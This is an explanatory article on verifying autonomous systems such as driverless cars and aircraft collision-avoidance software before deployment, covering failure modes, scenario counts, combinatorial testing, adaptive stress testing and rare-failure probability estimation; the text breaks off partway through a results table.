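# Verifying autonomous systems before deployment: the cost of searching for every failure and of repeating the search after changes

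## What does it take to verify an autonomous system before it is deployed?

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines an autonomous system as a machine or computer program that makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision. Examples include driverless cars, drones that inspect mines, and underwater vehicles that follow pipelines. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes autonomy from automation. A robot in an assembly plant may work unattended for days, but its makers control its surroundings so strictly that they can predict everything it does. Nobody controls a city street that strictly, so before releasing a driverless car, its manufacturer has to show by other means that it will behave safely there.

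Leahy and colleagues describe verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. It is called offline verification when engineers do it before the system operates, by analysis, simulation, testing or proof. Validation checks whether the system serves its purpose where people will use it. If the engineers who wrote a car's requirements thought only of pedestrians on foot, the car could meet every requirement and still be unfit for a street with wheelchair users. Someone ought to notice this during validation. Certification is an independent body's decision that a system complies with the regulations. Fisher and colleagues call it a legal assessment rather than a scientific one, and certifiers rely on standards, in which panels of experts give guidance on proving compliance. Usage varies, however. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) call the subject of *A Survey of Algorithms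 for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* "safety validation", although many of the algorithms they collect also serve for verification.

### A car, a crossing and one pedestrian

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, simulated a car approaching a point where a single pedestrian crosses the road. The car chooses its acceleration at every step using a fixed set of rules called the intelligent driver model, and the researchers gave it a blind spot. At each step, the pedestrian has a 0.96 probability of not accelerating and a 0.01 probability each of accelerating up, down, left or right on the map at 1 metre per second squared. The pedestrian's speed never exceeds 3 metres per second. A run ends when the car reaches the end of the road safely or collides with the pedestrian, meaning that the two overlap. This small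 example illustrates all the basic terms of the field.

A specification states precisely what the system must and must not do, and under which conditions. Here the car must never overlap with the pedestrian. Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for events over time, because it reduces ambiguity and lets a computer evaluate a recorded run. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation in which two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. This is a safety property, which says that a certain bad event never happens, so a single recorded run containing that event refutes it. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property. No finite recording can refute it, since the car might still arrive later. If the specification adds a deadline of 100 seconds, a 100-second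 recording is enough to show whether the car met it.

According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), many specifications guarantee some properties of a system on the assumption that others hold. If a car's makers assume that pedestrians move at no more than 3 metres per second, a collision with someone running faster falls outside the guarantee. Assumptions about the surroundings belong to the operational design domain, the conditions for which the makers designed the system, such as road types, weather, speeds and times of day. This domain can be narrow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) on fully automated vehicles originally covered vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and valet parking.

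A failure is an event in which the system violates its specification. A failure mode is a group of failures with a common mechanism. For example, all collisions in which the car does not detect a pedestrian because of its blind spot belong to one mode, even though the pedestrian's path differs each time, while collisions in which the car brakes too late for someone in plain view belong to another. The European Commission uses "failure" more narrowly, for a component or system that stops behaving as intended because of a fault. Under that definition, a car has not failed if all its parts work but its software overlooks a pedestrian in fog. The Commission treats such cases separately, as operational safety.

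A scenario is a course of events the system may face, and engineers describe it at several levels of detail. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, introduced the usual names:

- A functional scenario is a description in words, which experts can discuss while the design is still a concept: a car approaches a crossing while a pedestrian walks across.
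- A logical scenario has parameters with a range for each, and sometimes probabilities or conditions that link them. Corso and Kochenderfer's simulation fits here, since it draws the starting conditions of car and pedestrian at random from a range.
- A concrete scenario has one value for every parameter. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give one for a similar crossing: the car starts 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second, and the pedestrian starts 2 metres away, walking at 1 metre per second.

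Engineers can execute only concrete scenarios. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) calls a scenario a test case once it has criteria for passing and failing. In *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original definition doesn't make clear whether a concrete scenario fixes only the start or also everything that follows. The difference matters a lot in practice, because Koren and colleagues' numbers set where the pedestrian begins but not any later step, and the same start can lead to a collision or an uneventful crossing.

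### The model behind most of the methods

What happens after the start depends on the system and on disturbances, which are anything outside the system's control that a test can vary. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab name sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather. At the crossing, the disturbance is the pedestrian's acceleration.

At each step of the standard model, the environment is in some state $s$, which for the crossing consists of the positions and velocities of the car and the pedestrian. The system receives an observation $o$ of that state, possibly an incomplete one, and chooses an action $a$. A test program, called the adversary, picks a disturbance $x$. The action and the disturbance together produce the next state. The set $E$ contains the forbidden states, here all those in which the car and the pedestrian overlap, and a run that enters $E$ is a failure.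 Each disturbance has a probability $p(x \mid s)$, which engineers estimate from expert knowledge or from data. In the example, these probabilities are the 0.01s and the 0.96.

Corso and colleagues assume that the system and the environment are fixed, so only the disturbances can vary. From a given starting state, a sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ then determines the sequence of states, $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$. The function $f$ includes the road, the laws of motion and every decision the car makes.

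Researchers pose three tasks on this model. Falsification is the search for any $\mathbf{x}$ that makes the system fail, and it is useful for uncovering faults nobody suspected. Most-likely-failure analysis is the search for the failing $\mathbf{x}$ with the highest probability $p(\mathbf{x})$, so that engineers do not spend their time on a pedestrian who zigzags in a way no real one would. The remaining task is to estimate the probability of failure,

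$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \text{ violates the specification}\}\right],$$

which is the share of runs that fail when disturbances occur as often as they do in reality. Corso and colleagues consider this the figure that matters for acceptance and certification.

Koren and colleagues point out that the most likely failure also sets a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely. The bound applies to each failure separately, so the total probability of failure can be much higher. In the crossing example, if a run has ten steps from a fixed start, any particular run in which the pedestrian accelerates exactly twice has probability $0.01^2 \times 0.96^8$, or about 0.00007. If the most likely collision is one of these runs, no other single collision is more likely. But there are 720 such runs, and if 100 of them ended in a collision, the car would hit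 the pedestrian in at least 0.7 per cent of all runs, a hundred times the probability of the most likely collision.

### Where the evidence comes from

Testing means running the real system, on a track or on the road, and comparing what it does with what it should do. According to Menzel and colleagues, a test specification under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, includes the preconditions, environmental conditions, inputs over time, and expected behaviour with its acceptable variations. Testing gives direct evidence because it uses real sensors and brakes, but each pass covers only one concrete scenario on one occasion. Makers of driver-assistance systems could make up for this by driving many test kilometres, but Menzel and colleagues judged in 2018 that this was no longer economically acceptable for higher levels of automation.

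In simulation, the same control software drives through a virtual world. Engineers can stage thousands of near misses without endangering anyone, and they can choose every disturbance. The results are only as good as the models of the road, the sensors and the people. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a robotic arm for catching space debris, in which requirements that appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. UN News (2026) reported that the United Nations' June 2026 rules for driverless vehicles set strict credibility criteria for virtual testing tools and also call for track tests and real-world trials.

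Model checking starts from a mathematical model of the system, usually a set of states and the possible moves between them. A program explores every state the model can reach, and either returns a path into a forbidden state or establishes that there is none. At the crossing, engineers might divide the road into squares and the speeds into a few levels, so that the number of combinations is finite. The guarantee holds for this simplified model, and it applies to the real street only if the simplification left out nothing that matters. Decision rules suit the method well because they are already discrete. In one case from Farrell and colleagues' report, researchers used model checking to verify the decision-making of the Care-O-bot, a robot butler in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire.

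A proof derives the property from stated assumptions by logical steps, and it can cover infinitely many cases at once. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ stops within $v^2/2b$. For Koren and colleagues' car at 11.2 metres per second, with an assumed braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10.5 metres. The formula shows whether the car can stop in time for every speed and distance, without any runs. But the proof assumes that the brakes achieve the rate $b$ and that the car detects the pedestrian in time, and it gives no support to either assumption.

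Both model checking and proof need a mathematical description of the system's inner workings. Where no such description exists, or where it is too complicated to reason about, engineers use black-box methods, which rely only on inputs and outputs. Corso and colleagues regard these as often the only feasible option for large systems. A black-box search that finds no failure raises confidence in the system but, unlike model checking or proof, doesn't guarantee that no failure exists. Research teams also combine approaches. One group used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments on a robot that hands table legs to a human co-worker, and used the results of each to correct the models and requirements of the others.

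### What a safety case does with the evidence

No single result of this kind justifies putting a car on the road. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the crossing, the top claim might be that the car is acceptably safe around pedestrians in daylight. It would rest on narrower claims, such as that the car detects a pedestrian at 40 metres and that it stops in time after detecting one. Track tests of the sensors would support the detection claim, the braking proof would support the stopping claim, and simulations would support the claim that detection and stopping work together. A reviewer can then challenge a specific part of the argument, for instance by objecting that all the track tests took place at noon but the claim extends to dusk.

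Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft UN rules, contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold that every vehicle would have to meet. The final rules, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, are also built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Judging whether a vehicle is "acceptably safe" still requires a standard. The European Commission uses a comparative one, under which a risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

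Offline verification is limited to situations that engineers have imagined, sampled or captured in a formula, while a check during operation applies to whatever situation arises, including one that nobody foresaw. A runtime monitor, a component that checks the system or its surroundings while it operates, can detect that the brakes no longer slow the car as they should. Leahy and colleagues add that the monitor alone cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to safer roads. Engineers have to design and verify that response beforehand.

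### Cost and change

Autonomous systems are hard to verify partly because the number of possible cases multiplies with every road user, parameter and time step. For that reason, Leahy and colleagues rule out exhaustive testing as the main way to verify an autonomous system. Proof and model checking avoid running the cases one by one, but they still have to account for every possible execution, and Corso and colleagues note that these methods often have trouble with large problems. Farrell and colleagues, reporting in 2026 on a workshop of specialists, still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

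The other difficulty is that the results apply only to a fixed design and specification. New driving software changes $f$, and a sequence of steps by the pedestrian that the old car handled well may now end in a collision. A rule that the car must also keep a metre's distance enlarges $E$, so runs that used to pass become failures. If the car is allowed to drive past a school, the pedestrians it meets behave differently, which changes the probabilities. Some systems keep learning in service, so they depart from the design that engineers verified without anyone releasing a new version. Corso and Kochenderfer observed in 2020 that developing a safety-critical system generally means assessing a series of closely related versions, and that existing search methods generally started from scratch for each one.

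## Why can failure modes and scenarios not all be listed and checked?

### Faults in the car's own parts

Broken parts are the easiest failures to list, because engineers know every part they installed. Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, worked through such a list for a BMW system that was already in road tests. "Fail-operational" means that the car must keep driving after a fault, since the person inside may not be watching the road. The system therefore has two channels, each able to steer and brake. Seven linked decision programs, together called the arbitration logic, determine which channel controls the car. After a fault, the arbitration logic has 200 milliseconds to activate a mode that still works.

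The researchers counted 48 single faults, such as the loss of a control unit, a power supply or a signal connection. With two faults, the correct response can depend on which came first, so there are 48 × 47 = 2,256 double faults. For each case, they used model checking to check whether the arbitration logic reached the right mode no matter when the faults occurred within a set interval. Most single faults took about four minutes each. The double faults took seven days on an ordinary four-core computer. The researchers found one error, in which two operating modes became active at once if a communication bus recovered at a particular moment.

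Schmid and colleagues stopped at two faults because ISO 26262 generally treats combinations of three or more as safe. At the same pace, continuing would have taken this long:

| Faults in one run | Ordered cases | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,256 | 7 days |
| 3 | 103,776 | 322 days |
| 4 | 4,669,920 | 40 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, since they are calculated as if a triple fault took no longer to check than a double one. Checking only single and double faults makes sense if faults are independent. If each of three faults has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring on a given day, all three will occur on the same day about once in 10^15 days. But water in a wiring duct could cause all three together, so this reasoning holds only if the designers have ruled out such common causes.

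The check also covered less than "all double faults" suggests. Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020) describe the same project, with a list of 42 faults, in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*. Some of their first runs used up the computer's memory or went on for hours, so they limited each run to 70 steps of 10 milliseconds, or 0.7 seconds of driving. With that limit, 1,806 runs finished in about 30 hours on 40 processor cores. They also assumed that each fault occurs only once per run, which excludes a loose connector that cuts out twice. The check covered only the switching between channels, not whether the car notices a pedestrian.

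### Scenarios and sequences of moves

The list gets much longer once it includes the car's surroundings. Suppose ten parameters describe the pedestrian crossing: the speed and distance of the car, the speed, distance and direction of the pedestrian, the grip of the road, the rain, the height of the sun, the position of a parked van and the brightness of the pedestrian's clothes. With ten values for each, there are 10^10 concrete scenarios. If a simulation takes one second, one machine needs about 317 years to run them all, and 10,000 machines need about 12 days. A large company could afford that at least once. But with fifteen parameters, the same 10,000 machines would need about 3,170 years. With the original ten parameters but twenty values for each, they would need about 32 years.

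The scenarios so far specify only the starting conditions. Corso and Kochenderfer's simulated pedestrian also has five options at every step, so there are 5^50, or about 9 × 10^34, possible sequences over 50 steps. Adding a second pedestrian with the same options squares that number.

Most of these sequences are extremely unlikely, so engineers could start with the likeliest. In that simulation the pedestrian accelerates with a probability of only 0.04 at each step. The 19,801 sequences with at most two accelerations account for 68 per cent of all 50-step runs, and a single machine could simulate them in less than six hours. Sequences with at most five accelerations account for 98.6 per cent of runs, but there are 2.2 billion of them. About one run in 70 would still be unchecked, and those are the runs in which the pedestrian changes speed or direction most often. This is why researchers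 developed algorithms that direct the search towards dangerous sequences instead of simulating every one.

### Working from the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older way to keep the work manageable. Engineers list every component and every way it can break down, called its failure modes. For each failure mode, they work out the effect on the rest of the system, judge how serious that effect is, and record what would detect or contain the failure. In one row for a driverless car, they might list a frozen front camera image as the failure, the car's use of an outdated pedestrian position as the effect, and a comparison with the radar as the means of detection. The table grows only in proportion to the number of parts and the ways they can break.

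An FMEA table stays short because each row normally assumes that everything else works. According to Schmid and colleagues, FMEA covers the relevant faults and the states the system settles into afterwards, but it cannot handle the transitions between states, which can easily form billions of sequences. The error in the BMW system depended on exactly when a bus recovered, so a row for "bus fails" would not reveal it. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) describes FMEA and similar methods as approximate searches that follow only some of the paths a system can take.

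Rushby also explains why approximation is reasonable. Engineers can group similar circumstances and look for hazards, meaning broad conditions that could lead to harm, without working out every course of events. At the crossing, they could look for any moment when the pedestrian is in the car's path and closer than the car's stopping distance. This one condition covers an enormous number of the 5^50 sequences. Engineers still have to think of each condition and show that the car avoids it.

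A list of broken parts also leaves out failures in which nothing is broken. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, give the example of four vehicles at a four-way stop. Each obeys the right-of-way rule and waits for another, so none ever moves. An FMEA of any single vehicle would reveal no fault, because the problem arises from how the vehicles interact. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, classify gaps in the specification, such as the omission of wheelchair users, as requirements defects, separate from design or software faults.

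### Testing every pair of values

Engineers who cannot run all 10^10 scenarios can still make sure that every pair of values, such as heavy rain and a low sun, occurs in at least one test. Each test sets all ten parameters, so it covers 45 pairs. There are 4,500 pairs in total, so at least 100 tests are needed. Colbourn gives the general bound that covering every combination of values for any $t$ parameters, with $v$ values each, takes at least $v^t$ tests. In practice the crossing needs somewhat more than 100 tests, but fewer than 200 are enough, and running them takes under four minutes instead of the 317 years needed for all the scenarios.

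This is called combinatorial or t-way testing, and the table of tests is called a covering array. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, give the example of a word processor with ten font options, each on or off. The options have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests are enough to cover every combination of any three options. For $n$ parameters with $v$ values each, the number of tests grows in proportion to $v^t \log n$, so it rises slowly as parameters are added but quickly as $t$ increases. Covering all combinations of three parameters at the crossing takes at least 1,000 tests, and covering all combinations of six takes at least a million, which is still about 12 days of testing on one machine.

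The method works if failures depend on few parameters at a time. Kuhn and colleagues report that in a distributed database at NASA, 67 per cent of failures were each triggered by a single parameter value, 93 per cent by a combination of at most two, and 98 per cent by at most three. The other programs they describe, including a browser and software for medical devices, showed a similar pattern, reaching 100 per cent at four to six parameters. They consider testing pairs alone insufficient for critical software because it may miss 10 to 40 per cent of faults or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes coverage of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", although it states that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

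These figures come from failures that people had already noticed. A failure that requires eight unusual conditions at once would rarely occur, so it could easily be missing from the records. The programs were also conventional, and a fault in such a program often depends on a few explicit conditions in the code. A neural network that processes camera images has no such conditions. It responds to a huge number of pixel values, which labels like "rain" or "bright clothes" only summarise. *TestifAI* (2026), on the testing of deep learning systems, therefore treats the small number of interacting factors as an assumption of the method.

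The evidence for driving is encouraging but limited. In experiments by Klück and colleagues (2023), quoted in NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, tests of all three-way combinations found every type of fault on the researchers' list. Random testing and search-based testing did not always do so. But three-way coverage might not have caught the conditions behind a fatal crash that NIST attributes to four factors: a white truck, a bright sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Tests can cover every combination of three of these factors without ever including all four together.

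The guarantee also depends on how the testers define the parameters. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) shows this for AI models that answer questions about pictures, where testers alter both the picture and the question. Suppose there are five kinds of alteration for each, at four strengths. If "picture version" and "question version" are the only two parameters, each has 20 values and covering all pairs takes 400 tests. If kind and strength are separate parameters, as few as 25 tests might cover all pairs. This smaller set also achieves full pairwise coverage, but it guarantees far less. For example, a strongly blurred picture may never appear with a particular misspelling, because that combination involves three parameters.

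Distances and speeds cause a related problem, since testers have to reduce a continuous range to a few values. If a roof pillar hides the pedestrian only at distances between 12 and 14 metres, tests at 10 and 20 metres will miss it. The method also handles sequences poorly. Testers could treat each of the pedestrian's 50 steps as a parameter with five values, but if a collision requires particular moves at eight of those steps, they need at least 5^8 = 390,625 tests to be certain of including it. Finally, Kuhn and colleagues point out that someone must know the correct result of every test. A collision is easy to recognise, but it is harder to say whether a car that stopped for someone waiting at the kerb did the right thing.

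### Cases nobody listed

More computers or a well-chosen set of tests can help when a list is too long, but not when the dangerous condition is missing from it. The ten parameters of the crossing, for example, do not include a painted figure on the back of a van, so none of the 10^10 scenarios contains one.

Koopman and colleagues call the search for such conditions "necessarily incomplete" because the world has so many possible combinations and keeps changing. They see this search as the main reason for driving test vehicles on public roads. Test drives can reveal unusual road markings, vandalised signs, local habits that break the traffic rules, and people who behave differently because the car has no driver. Each discovery should lead to a new requirement, a new test case or a more realistic simulation. Even when test drives stop revealing new situations, some may remain.

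Safety standards generally require conclusive evidence that a system can cope with any critical mishap. In *System Design in the Era of IoT*, Sifakis (2018) argued that nobody can provide this evidence at design time for autonomous systems in an unpredictable environment. Sifakis and Harel extend the argument to conventional risk analysis, in which engineers identify each hazard in advance and then add a mechanism to detect it, contain it and recover from it. This suits electrical and mechanical faults, but Sifakis and Harel consider these a small part of the risk to an autonomous vehicle, and cite a study that lists 176 types of hazard in nine categories. They call the approach "prohibitive" in general for autonomous systems and would rely more on checks during operation.

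The number 176 gives 15,400 pairs, which a computer could work through, so it does not prove their point by itself. Their case is stronger for the actions of people and animals, because engineers have no parts list they can use to check that the analysis is complete.

### Restricting where the system operates

Manufacturers can also shorten the list by restricting the operational design domain. Sifakis and Harel accept that a vehicle confined to a mapped area meets far fewer configurations, and that its operators can install extra sensors along the route. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which a system with a narrower range of functions may need less human supervision.

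Restricting the operating conditions greatly reduces the number of scenarios. Suppose that a shuttle drives past the crossing only in dry weather, at midday and where parking is banned, so the rain, the sun and the parked van no longer vary. If a low speed limit and a well-kept road also halve the number of values for each of the seven other parameters to five, 5^7 = 78,125 scenarios remain, and one machine can simulate them in 22 hours.

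Under the restriction, the pedestrian still has five options at every step. Unlisted cases also remain, since a child can chase a ball into the road at midday too. The shuttle also needs a reliable way to detect that it has left its domain, for example when rain begins halfway along the route. If the operator later wants to run the shuttle from dawn to dusk, with ten heights of the sun to test, testing will take nine days instead of 22 hours. Koopman and colleagues add that a larger domain also makes the search for unknown requirements longer and more expensive.

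## How do search algorithms find failures without trying every case?

The simulated pedestrian at the crossing has about 9 × 10^34 possible sequences of moves over 50 steps. A search algorithm simulates a few thousand or a few million of them and uses the results to choose what to simulate next. If the car misses the pedestrian by half a metre in one run, the algorithm tries small variations of that run before trying runs in which the two never come near each other.

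### Measuring how close a run came to failing

Falsification is the search for any disturbances that cause a failure. To guide it, engineers usually give each run a robustness score, which Corso and colleagues describe as the degree to which the run satisfies the specification. A large positive score means the run stayed far from a violation, a small positive score means a near miss, and a negative score means a failure. At the crossing, the score can be the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. The algorithm then looks for the sequence of disturbances with the lowest score.

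The units of the score affect where the algorithm searches. For example, a rule may require two aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically. They break the rule only when both distances are too small, so the score at any moment is the larger of the two margins, where a margin is the distance minus its limit. Two aircraft 900 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet vertically have margins of 400 and −40 feet, so their score is 400. Another pair, 520 feet apart horizontally and 180 feet vertically, has margins of 20 and 80 feet, so its score is 80. The search therefore ranks the second pair as far closer to failure. If engineers divide each margin by its limit, both pairs score 0.8. Corso and colleagues warn that without such scaling, variables with large values can dominate the search.

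Simulated annealing is one way to lower the score. The algorithm changes the current sequence at random and keeps the new one if its score is lower. If the score is higher, it keeps the new sequence with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the increase and $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta = 2$ per metre, it accepts a change that widens the gap by half a metre 37 per cent of the time. If it never accepted a higher score, the search could get stuck at a near miss when no similar sequence causes a collision.

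Annealing needs only one number per run, but other algorithms also use the state of the simulation at each step. A rapidly exploring random tree stores all the states reached so far, picks a random target state, and applies a disturbance that moves the nearest stored state towards the target. It can continue from the middle of an earlier run if the simulator can return to that point. Las Vegas tree search tries long and extreme disturbances first, such as a pedestrian who accelerates as hard as possible for several steps, and refines them only if they don't lead to a failure.

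The search may also end at a collision that no driver could avoid. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure instead. It treats the choice of disturbances as a game of many moves, in which the adversary receives a reward at each step. Over many runs, a reinforcement learning algorithm learns which choices earn the most. Corso and Kochenderfer, who also carry what the adversary has learned over to later versions of a car, use the reward

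$$R = \lambda \log p(x \mid s) + \mathbb{1}\{s' \in E\}.$$

The second term is 1 if the next state $s'$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The first term is a penalty because the logarithm of a probability is negative, and the penalty grows as the disturbance becomes less likely. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total penalty depends on the probability of the whole sequence. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

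At the crossing, a step without acceleration has probability 0.96 and adds −0.04 to the sum of the logarithms, while an acceleration in a given direction has probability 0.01 and adds −4.6. For runs of ten steps, the totals are:

| Run | Sum of logarithms | Reward, λ = 0.01 | Reward, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration, no collision | −0.41 | −0.004 | −0.08 |
| One acceleration, collision | −4.97 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
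| Two accelerations, collision | −9.54 | 0.90 | −0.91 |

With λ = 0.01, the adversary gets a higher reward for any of these collisions than for a safe run, and a higher reward for the likelier collision than for the less likely one. With λ = 0.2, it gets a higher reward for doing nothing than for causing a collision that takes two accelerations. Engineers therefore have to keep λ small. Lee and colleagues also subtract the closest distance between the two vehicles from the reward when a run ends without a failure, so that the adversary can learn from near misses.

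*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a crossing. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and the study compared two learning algorithms for choosing these disturbances. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of disturbances. In each round it follows the branches that have earned the most reward, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, then adds a new branch and completes the run with random disturbances. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose a disturbance based on the current state.

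With one pedestrian starting 2 metres from the middle of the car's lane, the neural network needed 800,000 simulator steps and tree search needed 491 million. With two pedestrians, the network needed 1 million and tree search 1.6 billion. The tree-search figures are the average for a single search multiplied by 100, to allow for repeated searches. A single tree search took about 4.9 million steps with one pedestrian and 16 million with two, so the network's advantage over a single search is smaller. When one pedestrian started 4 metres away, a single tree search found a collision after 18,500 steps on average, while the network again took 800,000. But in all three cases, the network ended with a more probable collision.

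Only the case in which the pedestrian started 4 metres away revealed a fault in the car, which ignored people until they stepped onto the road. The researchers blamed the pedestrian in the other two cases. They suggested counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but that requires a formal definition of responsibility in traffic.

### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program, so the researchers could not see its internal state. They controlled the simulation through the seeds of its random number generator, since the same seeds always reproduce the same encounter. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally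 and 100 feet vertically of each other.

The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near collisions in 18. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 runs each, they found near collisions in 25. These are not failure rates, because the starting positions were already dangerous and the search made the pilots' movements as unfavourable as it could. A later version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 0.017 per cent of six million encounters simulated without such a search. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, the researchers could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one. With equal computing time, tree search clearly outperformed plain sampling, which draws disturbances as often as they occur in reality.

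Some of the failures revealed weaknesses in the design. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. In another, all three aircraft were told to climb and so did not separate vertically. This can happen because the aircraft coordinate only in pairs, a problem that the developers already knew about and were working on. Other near collisions occurred only when pilots made sudden, aggressive manoeuvres. Lee and colleagues considered these even rarer than their model predicted, because it left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive.

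The researchers also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the adversary for causing a near collision with one system but not the other. They did one search for failures of ACAS X alone and another for failures of TCAS alone. In each search, they tested 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. They found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. Adaptive stress testing also works on other aviation software. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports a case where the predicted route continued along an arc for about 3 nautical miles past the point where it should have ended.

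### Estimating how often failures happen

Engineers can estimate the total probability of failure by sampling runs at random and counting the failures, but this is slow when failures are rare. For a typical error of 10 per cent, they need to observe about 100 failures. If one run in 100,000 fails, that takes about ten million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing dangerous disturbances more often than they occur in reality and correcting for it afterwards. Let $p(\mathbf{x})$ be the real probability of a sequence of disturbances and $q(\mathbf{x})$ its probability in the test. The distribution $q$ is called the proposal. After $n$ runs, the estimate is

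$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\mathbf{x}_i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)}.$$

The ratio $p/q$ is the weight of a run. Suppose the test raises the probability that the pedestrian accelerates in each of the four directions from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowers the probability of no acceleration from 0.96 to 0.6. A ten-step run with two accelerations then has weight $(0.01/0.1)^2 \times (0.96/0.6)^8$, or about 0.43. If the run ends in a collision, it counts as 0.43 of a failure.

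This simple proposal gives unreliable estimates for longer runs. Over 50 steps, a run with two accelerations has a weight of about 63 million. Such a run would almost never come up in the test, so the estimate would usually be too low. If it did come up and ended in a collision, it would dominate the estimate. Engineers therefore need a proposal that produces failures in roughly the proportions in which they really occur.

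The ideal proposal draws only failing sequences, each in proportion to its probability $p(\mathbf{x})$, so $q^*(\mathbf{x}) = p(\mathbf{x})/P_{\text{fail}}$ for sequences that fail and zero for all others. Every weight then equals $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single run would give the exact failure probability. Nobody can construct this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown $P_{\text{fail}}$, so the methods approximate it in different ways.

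The cross-entropy method starts with a family of simple distributions, such as normal distributions with adjustable means and spreads, and improves the proposal in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of sequences from the current proposal and simulate them.
2. Select the most dangerous ones, typically the worst 1 to 20 per cent, even if none of them is a failure.
3. Fit a new proposal to this selection, using the weights $p/q$ to correct for the way the batch was drawn.
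4. Repeat until the selection consists of real failures, then calculate the weighted estimate.

Multilevel splitting also approaches failure gradually, but without a formula for the proposal. Engineers set a series of thresholds, such as gaps of 3 metres, 2 metres, 1 metre and so on down to a collision. At each threshold, they keep the runs that came closer, copy them, and vary the copies at random. The failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that pass each threshold. If a tenth of the runs pass each of six thresholds, the failure probability is one in a million, but no stage requires waiting for an event rarer than one in ten.

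### Choosing each disturbance to suit the situation

Both methods usually work with the whole sequence at once, which becomes difficult when it contains hundreds of values. A state-dependent proposal, $q(x \mid s)$, needs to choose only the next disturbance from the current state. If $v(s)$ is the probability of eventually failing from state $s$, and disturbance $x$ leads to state $s'$, the best choice is

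$$q(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

Suppose the pedestrian steps towards the road with probability 0.01, and the chance of a collision is 0.5 after that step and 0.001 after any other move. Then $v(s) = 0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001$, or about 0.006. Under the proposal, the pedestrian steps towards the road 83 per cent of the time.

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) trained a neural network to choose which disturbances to simulate. At first, the network imitates ordinary disturbances. The algorithm simulates a batch of runs and keeps a collection that favours those both close to failure and likely in reality. It then retrains the network on this collection and repeats the process. Near misses count a little, so the network can learn from them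 before the first failure appears.

The researchers compared methods on four simulated systems, with ten trials of 50,000 samples for each method. This is the average error of the estimates, as a percentage of the true failure probability:

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller balancing a pendulum | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 81 | 53 | 6 |
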